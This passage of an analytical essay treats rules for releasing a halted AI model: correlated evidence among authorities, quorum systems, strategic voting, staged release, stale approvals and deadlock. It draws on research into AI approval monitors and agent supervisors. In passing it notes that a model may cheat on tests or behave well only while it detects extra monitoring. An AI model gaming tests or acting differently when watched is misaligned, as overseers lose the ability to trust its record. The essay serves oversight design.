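In the earlier arithmetic, each of three authorities approved a dangerous model with probability 0.1, so all three did so with probability 0.001. Now suppose they all rely on one test report, which wrongly clears a dangerous model with probability 0.05, and that all three approve when it does. Otherwise they make separate mistakes as before. The probability of a wrongful release under the unanimous rule becomes

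0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

This is about 50 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the report. Adding authorities doesn't lower the probability. If five authorities read the report and all must agree, it is still 0.050, and they keep more of the safe models off than three would.

The shared report also changes what a split vote means:

| Result of the vote | Safe model | Dangerous model, separate evidence | Dangerous model, shared report |
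|---|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | 51.2% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Two approvals | 38.4% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| One approval | 9.6% | 24.3% | 23.1% |
| None | 0.8% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

With separate evidence, three approvals are 512 times more likely for a safe model than for a dangerous one. With the shared report, three approvals are only 10 times more likely for a safe model, while two approvals and a refusal are 15 times more likely. The model therefore looks safer with one refusal than with three approvals, because a misleading report would have persuaded all three authorities.

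*When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about courts whose judges may all be under the same influence. Its example is the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. A rule like this would work poorly for releasing an AI system from a halt, since the authorities could arrange for one of them to vote against release. A better response to a unanimous vote is to check where the evidence came from.

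*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) describes software that checks an AI agent's evidence before the agent may act. He and Yu warn that "counting receipts does not count independent sources", where a receipt is a record of one piece of evidence. They instead count the smallest number of underlying faults that could corrupt enough approvals to authorise an action. If all the authorities rely on one report, that number is one, however many of them sign. A second report can raise it to two, but He and Yu add that separating the evidence in this way does not make it statistically independent. For example, two laboratories might use the same test questions.

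### Authorities that could be wrong together

Distributed computing has a method for handling faults that occur together. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) study data copied across several servers, some of which may fail in arbitrary ways, including by giving false answers. The designer lists the "fail-prone sets", which are groups of servers that might fail together, perhaps because they are in the same building or run the same software. The method assumes that all the servers that are faulty at a given time belong to a single one of these sets. Anyone reading the data ignores an answer if all the servers that gave it belong to one fail-prone set. Any answer that remains must have come from at least one working server.

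A release rule can do the same with authorities. It lists the sets of authorities that could all be wrong together, and allows a release only if no listed set contains all the approvers. If any *f* authorities could be wrong together, the rule requires at least *f* + 1 approvals, so simply counting approvals is a special case.

Suppose A and B rely on report X, while C relies on report Y from a different laboratory. Each report wrongly clears a dangerous model with probability 0.05, independently of the other, and the authorities' own error rates are as before. The fail-prone sets are A with B, and C alone. The rule therefore requires approval from C and from at least one of A and B. With β, the relative cost of a wrongful release, at 4.5 as in the earlier example, the results are:

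| Rule | Wrongful release | Wrongful retention | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| One approval from each source | 0.033 | 0.232 | 0.38 |
| Unanimous | 0.009 | 0.488 | 0.53 |

The plain majority rule does worse because A and B can release the model based on report X alone. Requiring both sources cuts wrongful releases by more than half and keeps far fewer safe models off than unanimity does. Of these three rules, requiring both sources is best for any β between about 2.5 and 10.

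Malkhi and Reiter also use quorums, which are groups of servers large enough to act for the whole system, any two of which overlap. These would be useful for recording halts. Suppose five offices each hold a copy of the record, and one office may be unreliable. A new halt must reach four offices, and the company must ask four before it restarts the model. Any two groups of four share at least three offices, of which at least two are reliable. The company will see the halt if it accepts the newest entry that at least two offices agree on.

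More generally, if *f* of *n* offices may be unreliable, the company can count on answers from only *n* − *f*. Two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* offices. This overlap must be at least 2*f* + 1 to ensure that reliable offices outnumber unreliable ones, so *n* must exceed 4*f*. If authorities sign their entries digitally, an unreliable office can hide an entry but can't forge one. An overlap of *f* + 1 is then enough, so *n* only has to exceed 3*f*.

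### When a rule can be both safe and live

Requiring both sources gives C a veto, so C can keep a safe model off by mistake. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, sets out a condition for avoiding both wrongful release and wrongful retention. It uses two lists:

- The approval list contains the sets of authorities that might all wrongly approve a dangerous model.
- The refusal list contains the sets that might all refuse a safe model or never answer.

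A rule that is both safe and live exists if and only if no set on the approval list combines with a set on the refusal list to include every authority.

The example with A, B and C fails this test if C can wrongly refuse. Suppose A and B approve and C refuses. Either the model is dangerous and report X misled A and B, or the model is safe and C is mistaken. The votes are the same in both cases, so any rule must release the model in both or in neither.

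Adding a fourth authority, D, who also relies on report Y, would solve the problem. If one of the four wrongly refuses, each report still has a reader who approves. Requiring approval from any three of the four would also work, because any three include at least one reader of each report.

Counting can fail when authorities share more than one thing. Imagine nine authorities, each relying on one of three test reports and on one of three consulting firms to interpret it. One report and one firm may be wrong at the same time. If they are report 1 and firm 1, five of the nine authorities get the answer wrong:

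| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Firm 2** | Wrong | Right | Right |
| **Firm 3** | Wrong | Right | Right |

If the model is dangerous, the five authorities covered by one report and one firm might approve it. If it is safe, the same five might refuse, leaving only four approvals. A counting rule would have to reject five approvals and accept four, which is impossible. Giving some authorities more votes doesn't help, because under any weighting, some pair of one report and one firm covers at least five ninths of the votes.

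A rule based on the lists can tell the two cases apart by refusing a release when one report and one firm could account for all the approvals. One report and one firm could account for the five approvals, but not for the four, which involve two reports and two firms.

Zanolini tested both kinds of rule on AI monitors that approve payments. A rule that counted sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. However, no rule over those monitors passed the worst-case test.

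The guarantee depends on the lists being complete. If two authorities share a consultant and nobody lists it, the rule may release a dangerous model. The condition also assumes that the question is factual, so every correct authority would give the same answer. But whether a model is safe enough to run is partly a matter of judgment, and authorities can reasonably differ.

### Approving against one's own evidence

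Even authorities with separate evidence may not vote according to it. When release requires unanimous approval, an authority's vote changes the outcome only if all the others approve. An authority with worrying evidence might therefore decide its vote by supposing that all the others found the model safe. In that case its own evidence is probably misleading, so it approves. If several authorities reason this way, they can release a model that most of them had evidence against.

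Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked this out for juries that must agree unanimously to convict. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to releasing a dangerous model, since both happen only if everyone votes for them. Acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to keeping a safe model off. Their argument rests on several assumptions:

- All voters have the same goals and weigh the two mistakes in the same way.
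- Each has one private piece of evidence, which may be wrong, and the errors are independent.
- Everyone knows how accurate the evidence is.
- They vote at the same time, without talking first.

Suppose β is again 4.5 and one of the three authorities with separate evidence has unfavourable evidence. If the other two vote on their own evidence and both approve, the three pieces of evidence together are 14.2 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. This ratio is above 4.5, so the authority with unfavourable evidence does better to approve.

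But if authorities always approved, their approvals would contain no information, and one with unfavourable evidence ought to refuse. The equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, lies in between. An authority with unfavourable evidence approves with a probability *s* that makes approving and refusing equally good:

(0.2 ÷ 0.9) × ((0.8 + 0.2*s*) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*s*))² = 4.5

The first factor compares how often safe and dangerous models produce unfavourable evidence, and the squared factor does the same for the other two approvals. The solution is *s* = 1/11, or about 9%. Each authority now approves a dangerous model with probability 0.18 instead of 0.1, and wrongful release under unanimity rises from 0.001 to 0.006. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

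| Authorities, all of which must agree | Approve against own evidence | Wrongful release, honest voting | Wrongful release, strategic voting | Wrongful retention, honest voting | Wrongful retention, strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 49% | 45% |
| 5 | 34% | 0.001% | 1.2% | 67% | 51% |
| 27 | 85% | Almost 0 | 1.9% | 99.8% | 56% |

Under a unanimity rule, adding authorities makes wrongful release more likely, although the rule is meant to prevent it. With three authorities, unanimity still releases fewer dangerous models than a two-of-three rule, at 0.6% against 2.8%. With five, unanimity releases more dangerous models and blocks more safe ones than a three-of-five rule, which releases 0.9% of dangerous models and blocks 5.8% of safe ones. Under the three-of-five rule, the authorities have no reason to vote against their evidence, because one authority's vote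 decides the outcome only when the other four are evenly split.

Under unanimity, the probability of wrongful release doesn't fall to zero, however many authorities there are. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this the "Jury Paradox". There is also an equilibrium in which every authority refuses release regardless of the evidence, because no single authority can change the result by approving.

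An authority should be careful about reasoning this way. Suppose A has unfavourable evidence and knows that B and C both approved. If A assumes that B and C had separate evidence, it gets the figure of 14.2 and approves. If B and C in fact relied on one report with the 0.05 error rate, the correct figure is 2.4, and A should refuse.

### Experiments with mock juries

Researchers have tested the theory by giving people private clues and paying them for correct group decisions. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) used groups of three and six. The experiment varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group first discussed the case through a straw poll.

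Many people voted against their own evidence under unanimity. According to the review in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022), people whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts a larger increase with group size.

The group results fit the theory less well. Under a unanimity rule, groups of three convicted 19% of innocent defendants and groups of six convicted 3%, whereas the theory predicts that the rate rises with group size. Individuals behaved strategically, but the abstract of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

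Anderson and colleagues used groups of 12 students. Each round, they rolled a die to choose between two cups of marbles, one standing for guilt and the other innocence. Each student privately saw one marble, which matched the chosen cup three times in four. A correct group decision earned everyone $4, a wrongful acquittal $2 and a wrongful conviction nothing.

| Conviction requires | Predicted votes to convict on innocent evidence | Observed, voting at the same time | Predicted convictions of innocent defendants |
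|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 72% | 19% | 6% |
| 10 of 12 | 39% | 15% | 4% |

The predicted 6% rate of convicting an innocent defendant is far higher than the rate of about one in 17 million trials expected if all 12 had voted on their own evidence. But the students were much less strategic than the theory assumes. When they voted at the same time, the groups convicted only twice in 120 rounds, and every mistake was an acquittal. About half the defendants were expected to be guilty, so the groups acquitted nearly all the guilty ones.

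This suggests that requiring unanimous approval from a large group of AI authorities is more likely to keep safe models off than to release dangerous ones. The conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from students guessing about marbles, and regulators may behave differently. For example, a regulator might find it easier to approve a release against its own evidence when 11 other agencies have signed and would share the blame.

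### Talking before the vote

Real juries and most regulators talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues that a straw poll before the binding vote can lead jurors to reveal their private evidence, so they no longer have to guess what the others know.

In the example with three authorities, the unanimous and two-of-three release rules would lead to the same decision after an honest straw poll. All three authorities would want to release the model if at least two pieces of evidence were favourable, and they would vote accordingly.

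People seem to be fairly honest in such polls. In the experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, about 90% revealed their evidence, and when the poll was not tied, people followed its result 83% of the time.

But those people all wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that A would release the model only if all three pieces of evidence were favourable, while B and C would accept two. If only B's evidence is unfavourable, B still wants the release. Under a unanimity rule, B has a reason to hide its evidence, because A would refuse if it saw it. Under a two-of-three rule, B and C could release the model without A, so B would have no need to hide it. A unanimity rule can therefore discourage people from sharing the evidence it was meant to bring together.

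Feddersen, who has also studied deliberation with the political scientist David Austen-Smith, had similar doubts. Chen (2002) quotes him in *Judging the Jury Vote* as saying that unanimity doesn't seem to "promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

### Checks before a release

Some procedures that take fairly little effort would help with both shared evidence and strategic voting. The simplest is for each authority to name the tests, data and people behind its approval, so that whoever applies the release rule can count sources as well as signatures. They may have to trace the sources quite far back, since two laboratories might both depend on logs that the halted company supplied. Because a model may cheat on tests, at least one source should probably be something other than a behavioural test, such as incident records or an inspection of the repair.

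Authorities should also publish their reasons, and each could state whether it would have approved if the decision had been its alone. An authority that would not have approved alone is relying on the others, and reviewers can discount its approval. However, a company could use a public list of who depends on whom to choose which laboratory to pressure. Malkhi and Reiter raise the same concern about revealing fail-prone sets to attackers. Their design for hiding the sets needs at least five servers for every one that may be faulty. Regulators usually have to explain their decisions to the public, so hiding the list is unlikely to be practical for them.

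Finally, each authority should record its view before it sees anyone else's. When the 12-person groups in Anderson and colleagues' experiment voted one after another under unanimity, people whose evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict 56% of the time, compared with 19% when everyone voted at once. Voting in turn still produced more correct verdicts, because it led to fewer wrongful acquittals. It also produced the only wrongful convictions, though these were very rare. Hiding the votes therefore makes most sense when wrongly releasing a system would be much worse than wrongly keeping it halted.

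A secret vote that is also final would recreate the conditions in which Feddersen and Pesendorfer expect strategic voting. The secret vote would work better as a straw poll, after which the authorities would exchange their evidence and then hold the binding vote. Any authority that changed its position between the two votes would have to publish the evidence that led to the change.

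## Releasing in sequence and in stages

Under sequential release, authorities vote in turn, as some of the mock juries did, and the process stops at the first refusal. Staged release lowers the restriction one level at a time. A sequential release need not be staged, since three authorities can sign in turn and then switch a model fully on in one afternoon. A single authority can also release in stages, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June.

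### A chain of approvals

Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a hierarchy if each level reviews only the projects that the level below has approved. A project therefore needs every level's approval, as it would in a committee that must be unanimous. If each of *n* reviewers approves a project with probability *p*, whatever the others decide, the hierarchy and the committee both accept it with probability *p*ⁿ.

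They differ in how much work they do. A committee of *n* members always carries out *n* reviews. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer has to look at the project with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected number of reviews is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *p*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *p*)

With the error rates from the earlier examples, a sequence takes an average of 1.11 reviews for a dangerous model and 2.44 for a safe one, compared with three in a committee. A sequence therefore saves a lot of work if most companies apply before fixing the fault, but not much if they apply only after fixing it.

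Sah and Stiglitz also derive the best number of authorities in a chain. With β at 4.5 and free reviews, the expected loss is 0.65 for one authority, 0.41 for two and 0.49 for three. If a wrongful release caused ten times as much loss, three would be best. A shorter chain is better when reviews are expensive.

A majority rule can save work in the same way. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) gives the example of a department whose professors must choose between two candidates. Assessing candidates takes time, so the department asks two professors first and consults others only if those two disagree. Under a two-of-three release rule, A and B would review the model first, and C would review it only if they disagreed, which would happen for 32% of safe models and 18% of dangerous ones. The outcome is always the same as if all three had voted.

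### How long each rule takes

Reviewing in sequence can save reviews, but it takes longer. Suppose all three authorities will approve, and each takes a random time that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, independently of the others. In sequence, the three reviews take 30 days on average. If all three start at once, the first approval arrives after an average of 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 days. Two authorities are then still working, so the second approval takes another 10 ÷ 2 = 5 days on average, and the third takes 10 more, for a total of about 18.3 days.

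| Rule | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All three, in sequence | 30 days | 42% |
| All three, in parallel | 18.3 days | 14% |
| Two of three, in parallel | 8.3 days | 0.7% |
| Any one, in parallel | 3.3 days | 0.01% |

With 27 authorities, the average would be 270 days in sequence and 39 in parallel.

If a company loses $2 million for each day its model is off, the extra 11.7 days that sequential review takes cost it about $23 million. In return, the authorities save about half a review per safe model. Sah and Stiglitz likewise note that a hierarchy compares better with a committee when reviews are expensive, but has the highest cost of delay.

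The exponential distribution simplifies the calculations but describes real reviews badly. It gives each authority nearly a 10% chance of finishing on the first day, and an authority that has worked for 20 days still needs another 10 on average. Real reviews have a minimum length because tests take time to run. If every review took exactly 10 days, the sequence would still take 30 days, but every parallel rule would take only 10.

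Review times are probably not independent. If all three authorities are waiting for the same laboratory, requiring two approvals instead of three saves little time. In a sequence, B may finish faster by reusing A's work. The figures also leave out refusals, and an authority that never answers would make the average wait infinite under any rule that needs its approval.

### Who goes first and who goes last

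As long as each authority judges independently, the order of their reviews affects the cost but not which models the chain releases. The cheapest order starts with the authority that has the lowest ratio of review cost to probability of refusal. If A's review costs $1 million and A refuses half the time, while B's costs $200,000 and B refuses a fifth of the time, starting with B costs $1 million on average and starting with A costs $1.1 million.

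The last authority to decide has the strongest bargaining position, because its approval is the only one the company still needs. It also has the most recent information, so an authority whose evidence goes out of date quickly, such as one that tracks current hacking methods, should probably go late.

Order matters much more once authorities copy each other. In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because others' earlier decisions outweigh it, so their decisions tell later observers nothing new. The economist Abhijit Banerjee described this kind of herding in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in separate work that year. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2024 review of the research since then, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that people can pool information efficiently by watching others, but that a cascade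 can stop learning completely.

The three authorities' error rates are enough to produce one. With β at 4.5, a release makes sense only if the evidence is more than 4.5 times likelier for a safe model than for a dangerous one. Favourable evidence is 8 times likelier for a safe model, and unfavourable evidence 0.22 times. Each authority sees the earlier approvals but not the evidence behind them, and decides as though nobody would review the model afterwards:

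| Authority | Earlier approvals | Ratio if its own evidence is unfavourable | Decision in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.22 | Refuse |
| B | A | 8 × 0.22 = 1.8 | Refuse |
| C | A and B | 8 × 8 × 0.22 = 14.2 | Approve |

C approves regardless of its own evidence, so its signature is no evidence that the model is safe. Any authority after C would do the same, and the chain of three therefore works like a chain of two. It wrongly releases 1% of dangerous models instead of 0.1%, but keeps only 36% of safe models off instead of 49%. With β at 4.5 this is an improvement, because three levels were too many.

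Refusals can also cascade when authorities decide separately, as countries do. If the first country refuses, a second country with favourable evidence gets a ratio of 0.22 × 8 = 1.8 and refuses as well. The third learns nothing from the second country's refusal, so it reasons the same way. With these error rates, the first regulator mistakenly refuses a safe model 20% of the time, and that mistake could keep the model off in every country. Real regulators are unlikely to be so consistent. The mock jurors who voted in turn often, but not always, went against their own evidence.

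### Ways to limit copying

Several remedies are available, and each costs something.

- **Sealed opinions.** A secret straw poll prevents copying, but every authority then has to review every case, so the sequence no longer saves any work.
- **Passing on the evidence.** A cascade starts because a signature reveals so little. If B and C receive A's test results, they can weigh those results along with their own, though this takes longer and may spread dangerous details.
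- **Separate questions.** If A examines hacking and B examines medical advice, A's approval gives B no reason to skip its own work. The danger is that nobody examines the model as a whole.
- **The most accurate authority last.** Say one authority makes each kind of mistake only 5% of the time, while the other two have the usual error rates. If it goes last, its unfavourable evidence outweighs two approvals (8 × 8 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 3.4, which is below 4.5), and the chain wrongly releases 0.05% of dangerous models. If it goes first, the third authority copies, and the figure is 0.5%. The drawback of putting it last is that the other two may spend weeks on a model that the expert would have refused at once.

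### Lowering the restriction in stages

A staged release lets a halted model start building a record of safe operation. In the earlier alarm example, the probability of danger was about 4.3% after the alarm, and normal operation required less than 1%. Level 2, with vetted users and no tools, might be acceptable immediately. If it prevents 95% of the harm from a dangerous model and keeps half the benefit of a safe one, running the model at that level is acceptable when the probability of danger is below about 9%.

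The record at level 2 can then support the next step. Suppose a dangerous model causes an incident on 5% of days at that level, and a safe one on 0.5%. A day without an incident is about 1.05 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one, so 33 such days in a row would bring the probability that the model is dangerous below 1%.

Quiet days are only informative if the fault could appear at that level. A model that misuses tools will look harmless for as long as its tools are off. A model that can detect extra monitoring may also behave well only until the monitoring ends. Each step therefore needs a test of whatever it is about to restore, as well as a good record at the level before. A plan for the model in the example might look like this:

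| Step | Evidence required first | Observation afterwards | Return condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2: vetted users | Inspection of the repair, and tests for the original fault | 14 days | The fault recurs: back to 3 |
| 2 to 1: all users | Records from vetted users, and tests for misuse by the public | 30 days | The fault recurs, or incidents exceed a set number: back to 2 |
| 1 to 0: tools on | Tests of tool use on isolated computers | 60 days | Any unauthorised action: back to 1, or to 3 if it is serious |

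The periods are illustrative. A return is a new halt, so any one authority should be able to order it without a vote. It is harder to decide how many incidents should trigger a return. If the incident rates stay at 0.5% for safe models and 5% for dangerous ones over the 44 days before tools come back, returning a model after one incident would send back 20% of safe models and miss 10% of dangerous ones. Waiting for two incidents would send back only 2% of safe models but miss 35% of dangerous ones.

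A designer could also add a step between levels 1 and 0, in which the model may use tools but its actions take effect only after a delay, during which an authorised person can cancel them. Perez proposes such delays for AI agents in general, such as holding a bank transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Perez would limit delays to actions harmful enough to justify them, since waiting can itself be dangerous.

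Releasing a system in stages multiplies the time that approvals take. If all three authorities must approve all three steps, the approvals alone take an average of 90 days when the authorities review one after another and 55 when they review at the same time. The authorities could instead approve the whole plan at the start and name someone to certify each step. Perez similarly wants emergency orders to specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them.

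### Restarting plants, trains and aircraft

Chemical plants treat a restart as a hazardous operation. OSHA's standard on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown. After a significant modification, the operator must also carry out a safety review before hazardous chemicals enter the process. The review confirms, among other things, that the equipment matches its design, procedures are adequate and workers have completed their training.

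The system around an AI agent may likewise need a check. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. If the company just turns the agent back on, the agent may resume a job that made sense three weeks ago but no longer does. The company should probably clear these tasks and instructions, or have someone approve each one, before it restores the model's access to its tools.

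Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which allowed a partial restart after a warning. A driver whose train set off a small explosive charge on the rail had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A missing signal therefore never restored normal running, whereas a halt under the FRONTIER Act could end because an official did nothing. An AI release plan could likewise keep the model at its current level until somebody certifies the next step, even after the observation period has ended.

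Aviation regulators apply the conditions for release to each aircraft separately. In 2013, after two battery incidents, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 and let each aircraft fly again only once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. As Perez points out, neither this order nor the one on the 737 MAX set a date for the fleet's return or required the accident investigation to finish first. Removing the risk was enough. Doing that is harder for AI. Engineers can contain a battery fire without knowing exactly how it starts, but a patch for one dangerous behaviour may leave its cause in place.

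### Approvals that go out of date

If the authorities review in sequence and each review takes 10 days on average, A's approval is 20 days old on average when C signs. With parallel review, the earliest of the three approvals is still 15 days old on average when the last arrives.

A safety judgment can become wrong while nothing appears to be happening. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without help from the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

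The simplest response to a change is to cancel every approval and start again, but this can take a long time. If the company changes its model at random, once a month on average, a three-step sequence that restarts after every change takes about 41 days instead of 30. With weekly changes, it takes about 93 days. The company could avoid these delays by not changing the model during the review, but it may have to fix faults that the review finds.

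A better response is to renew only the approvals that the change affects. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, designed a system that does this for AI agents in businesses. An agent may work for hours while policies, facts or software change. When it proposes an action, it lists what the proposal depends on, and a central service compares that list with the current state immediately before allowing the action. If something relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent has to redo the work. In one example, a company is checking a new supplier when the tax standard changes. The tax check and the final approval lapse, but the legal check remains valid.

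Authorities could do the same by listing in each approval the model version, safeguards, test reports and restriction level that it covers. If A has already signed, the rules might be:

| What changes after A signs | Approvals to renew |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | All of them, because any behaviour may have changed |
| A safeguard | Those that relied on the safeguard |
| A new tool for the model | Those that cover tool use |
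| A laboratory withdraws a test report | Those based on the report |
| B imposes a new halt | B has to lift the halt; A renews only if B's evidence bears on what A examined |
| The company's billing system | None |

Under majority release, earlier votes to release a model shouldn't override a later halt for a newly discovered fault. Suppose A and C have voted for release, and B then discovers a new fault and halts the model. A and C cast their votes without knowing about the fault, but they can still outvote B after they have seen the evidence.

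Renewing only some approvals after a change is safe only if each authority has listed everything its approval depends on. If A doesn't realise that its tests relied on a safeguard, its approval will wrongly stay in force when that safeguard changes. A cautious rule would cancel every approval after any change that no list mentions, unless the authorities agree that the change is irrelevant. Software can at least detect changes reliably, by comparing digital fingerprints of the model and its components with those in the approvals.

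Salas tested the design only in local prototypes with invented workflows, and makes no claim about how it would perform in production. In one test, every action passed through the central service, and its 18 commands produced 18 actions. When some programs had their own credentials, they carried out eight more actions without permission. The system detected all eight by comparing records afterwards, but could not undo them. Similarly, checking the approvals won't stop an engineer at the company who can restart the model directly.

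### A step that the authorities can still refuse

An authority can also order a halt during the restart. Suppose the company checks at 2:00 p.m. that every approval is current, then starts loading the model onto its servers. Loading takes 20 minutes, and B orders a halt at 2:05. If the model goes live automatically once it has loaded, it will start serving users 15 minutes after B ordered the halt.

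In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) analysed this problem for an AI agent that releases software, using a Petri net, a diagram in which marks move between places as events occur. A mark can stand for an approval, and a deployment uses it up, so nobody can use one approval twice. The same principle suits a staged release. If a model returns to level 3 after a failed restart, the old approvals have been used up and the authorities have to give new ones.

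In Gu and Zhu's example, an incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no software may go live during a freeze. They computed which actions a supervising program could safely allow. In a version where the infrastructure completes every rollout once it has started, an incident could always occur before the rollout finished, so the only safe supervisor was one that never let a rollout start.

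Splitting the rollout into two phases solved the problem. The infrastructure first prepares the software without making it public, then publishes it in a separate step that the supervisor can refuse. During a freeze, the supervisor can allow everything except publication. If a freeze begins between the two phases, the software stays unpublished until the freeze ends.

To release a halted model, the company would load it without connecting any users, check the approvals and standing halts again, and only then open access. In the example, the company would find B's halt during that second check.

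The proof assumes that the net tracks the real system accurately and that no action bypasses the supervisor. There is also a short gap between the last check and the model going live. This gap matters less for a hosted model, because B's halt can take the model down within minutes. Publishing a model's weights is closer to the case that Gu and Zhu studied, since no later halt can recall the copies. For published weights, the last check should come immediately before the files go public.

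## Preventing and breaking deadlock

The last check before a restart may reveal a halt that nobody is available to lift. Authority B may have closed its office since it imposed the halt, or it may not be responding. The company then cannot restart its model, even if it has fully repaired the fault.

### Refusal and deadlock

In a deadlock, no repair or evidence would be enough to get the model approved. If authority B has examined the model, thinks it dangerous and would approve it after a better repair, the release rule is working as intended, even if B's refusal keeps the model off for years.

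Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, makes a similar distinction for software that controls AI agents. Before an agent acts, the software checks whether the agent still has the authority to do so. In a payments example, the check needs the account's status, the transfer limit and a risk indicator. If all three are available and the transfer is over the limit, the software denies it. If the uncertainty about the risk indicator is 0.35 and the maximum is 0.2, the software cannot determine whether the agent has authority, so it holds the transfer, looks for the missing information and tries again. Fernandez argues that the agent will eventually resume, but only if that information becomes available.

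Refusal and deadlock look the same from the outside, because in both cases the model is off and an approval is missing. Requiring each authority that refuses release to state what would change its decision would help distinguish them. An authority that would refuse even a model everyone knew to be harmless has created a deadlock, no matter how promptly it responds to requests.

### How a release gets stuck

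The simplest cause of deadlock is that B receives the request and does not reply. B might still be working on it or might have lost the file, and only a missed deadline will show that something is wrong.

If B no longer exists, messages to it are returned undelivered, or a successor replies that it never inherited B's powers. B's disappearance could go unnoticed for years, because others need B's consent only to lift a halt.

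Authorities can also wait for each other in a circle. Suppose A wants to see B's security review before it decides, B wants C's privacy report, and C wants A's medical findings. None of them can act, even though all three are willing to. Drawing an arrow from each authority to the one it is waiting for reveals the loop. A fixed order of approval prevents such loops. In the Cruise case, the Commission apparently tied part of its suspension to the DMV's, but the DMV's order did not require the DMV to wait for the Commission, so the two agencies were not deadlocked.

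Contradictory conditions are harder to spot because each may be reasonable on its own. A might release the model only if it refuses all questions about drug doses, while B, which oversees emergency care, requires it to answer them. The company could satisfy either condition but not both. Sometimes conditions conflict only because current technology is limited. For example, there may be no existing filter that blocks 99.99% of attacks and hardly ever blocks a harmless request. A better filter would resolve the conflict, so it isn't strictly a deadlock, but the company may wait years for one.

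Finally, an authority may ask for evidence that only the halted model can produce. If it requires 90 days of operation without an incident while the model is off, the count stays at zero. Fernandez's software would keep searching for the missing information forever.

Rules that are sensible individually can also block all progress when combined. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested software that supervises AI coding agents and accepts a step only if the records of the task, the code and the report all match. The trial used 20 bug-fixing tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. Of the 19 scorable runs, seven produced code that fixed the bug, but none reached the final confirmation. An ordinary coding agent without these controls fixed 14 of 20. The researchers call the trial exploratory because it was small and they stopped it early after seeing interim results. Some runs might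 also have finished with more time. Still, the trial shows that a procedure can reject all finished work, even when some of it is correct.

### The nonblocking condition

Engineers can test precisely for deadlock using supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for designing controllers of systems such as factory lines. A system is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, some permitted path leads to completion. For a halted model, completion means running again.

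A designer can check a release rule for deadlock by marking the completed states, then repeatedly marking every state from which one permitted step leads to a marked state. Any reachable state still unmarked when no more can be marked is a deadlock.

Suppose each of three authorities has approved release, is undecided, or no longer exists. A refusal counts as undecided because the authority may change its mind, and an approval lapses if the authority that gave it ceases to exist. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Under unanimous release, the 19 combinations with at least one missing authority are deadlocks. Under a two-of-three rule, only the seven with at least two missing authorities are deadlocks. Neither rule produces deadlocks if the law names a successor to take over the vote of any abolished authority.

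The condition requires only that a path exists, not that anyone takes it. If B never answers, the rule is still nonblocking because B could always approve later, so the rule also needs deadlines. The condition also doesn't ensure safety, since a rule that let any junior official restart any model would satisfy it.

### When authorities cannot be reached

Suppose seven authorities supervise a model, and each is independently unreachable with probability 0.05. Unanimous release deadlocks if even one is missing, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.302. A four-of-seven rule deadlocks only if at least four are missing, which happens with probability of about 0.0002. The last column below shows how much safety is lost under each rule, assuming, as before, that each authority approves a dangerous model with probability 0.1, and that all seven answer.

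| Approvals required | Chance that release is stuck | Chance of wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 30.2% | 0.00001% |
| 6 of 7 | 4.4% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

Requiring approval from all but one of the authorities removes most of the risk of deadlock and keeps wrongful releases very rare. The exception is a fault that only one authority can recognise, because the system could be released without that authority's approval.

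Majority release is much less reliable when authorities are absent at the same time. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of absence come from a government shutdown that closes all seven offices at once. The chance that four-of-seven release is stuck then rises a hundredfold, to 2%. The chance that unanimous release is stuck falls to 21%, because the absences overlap more.

### What each remedy gives up

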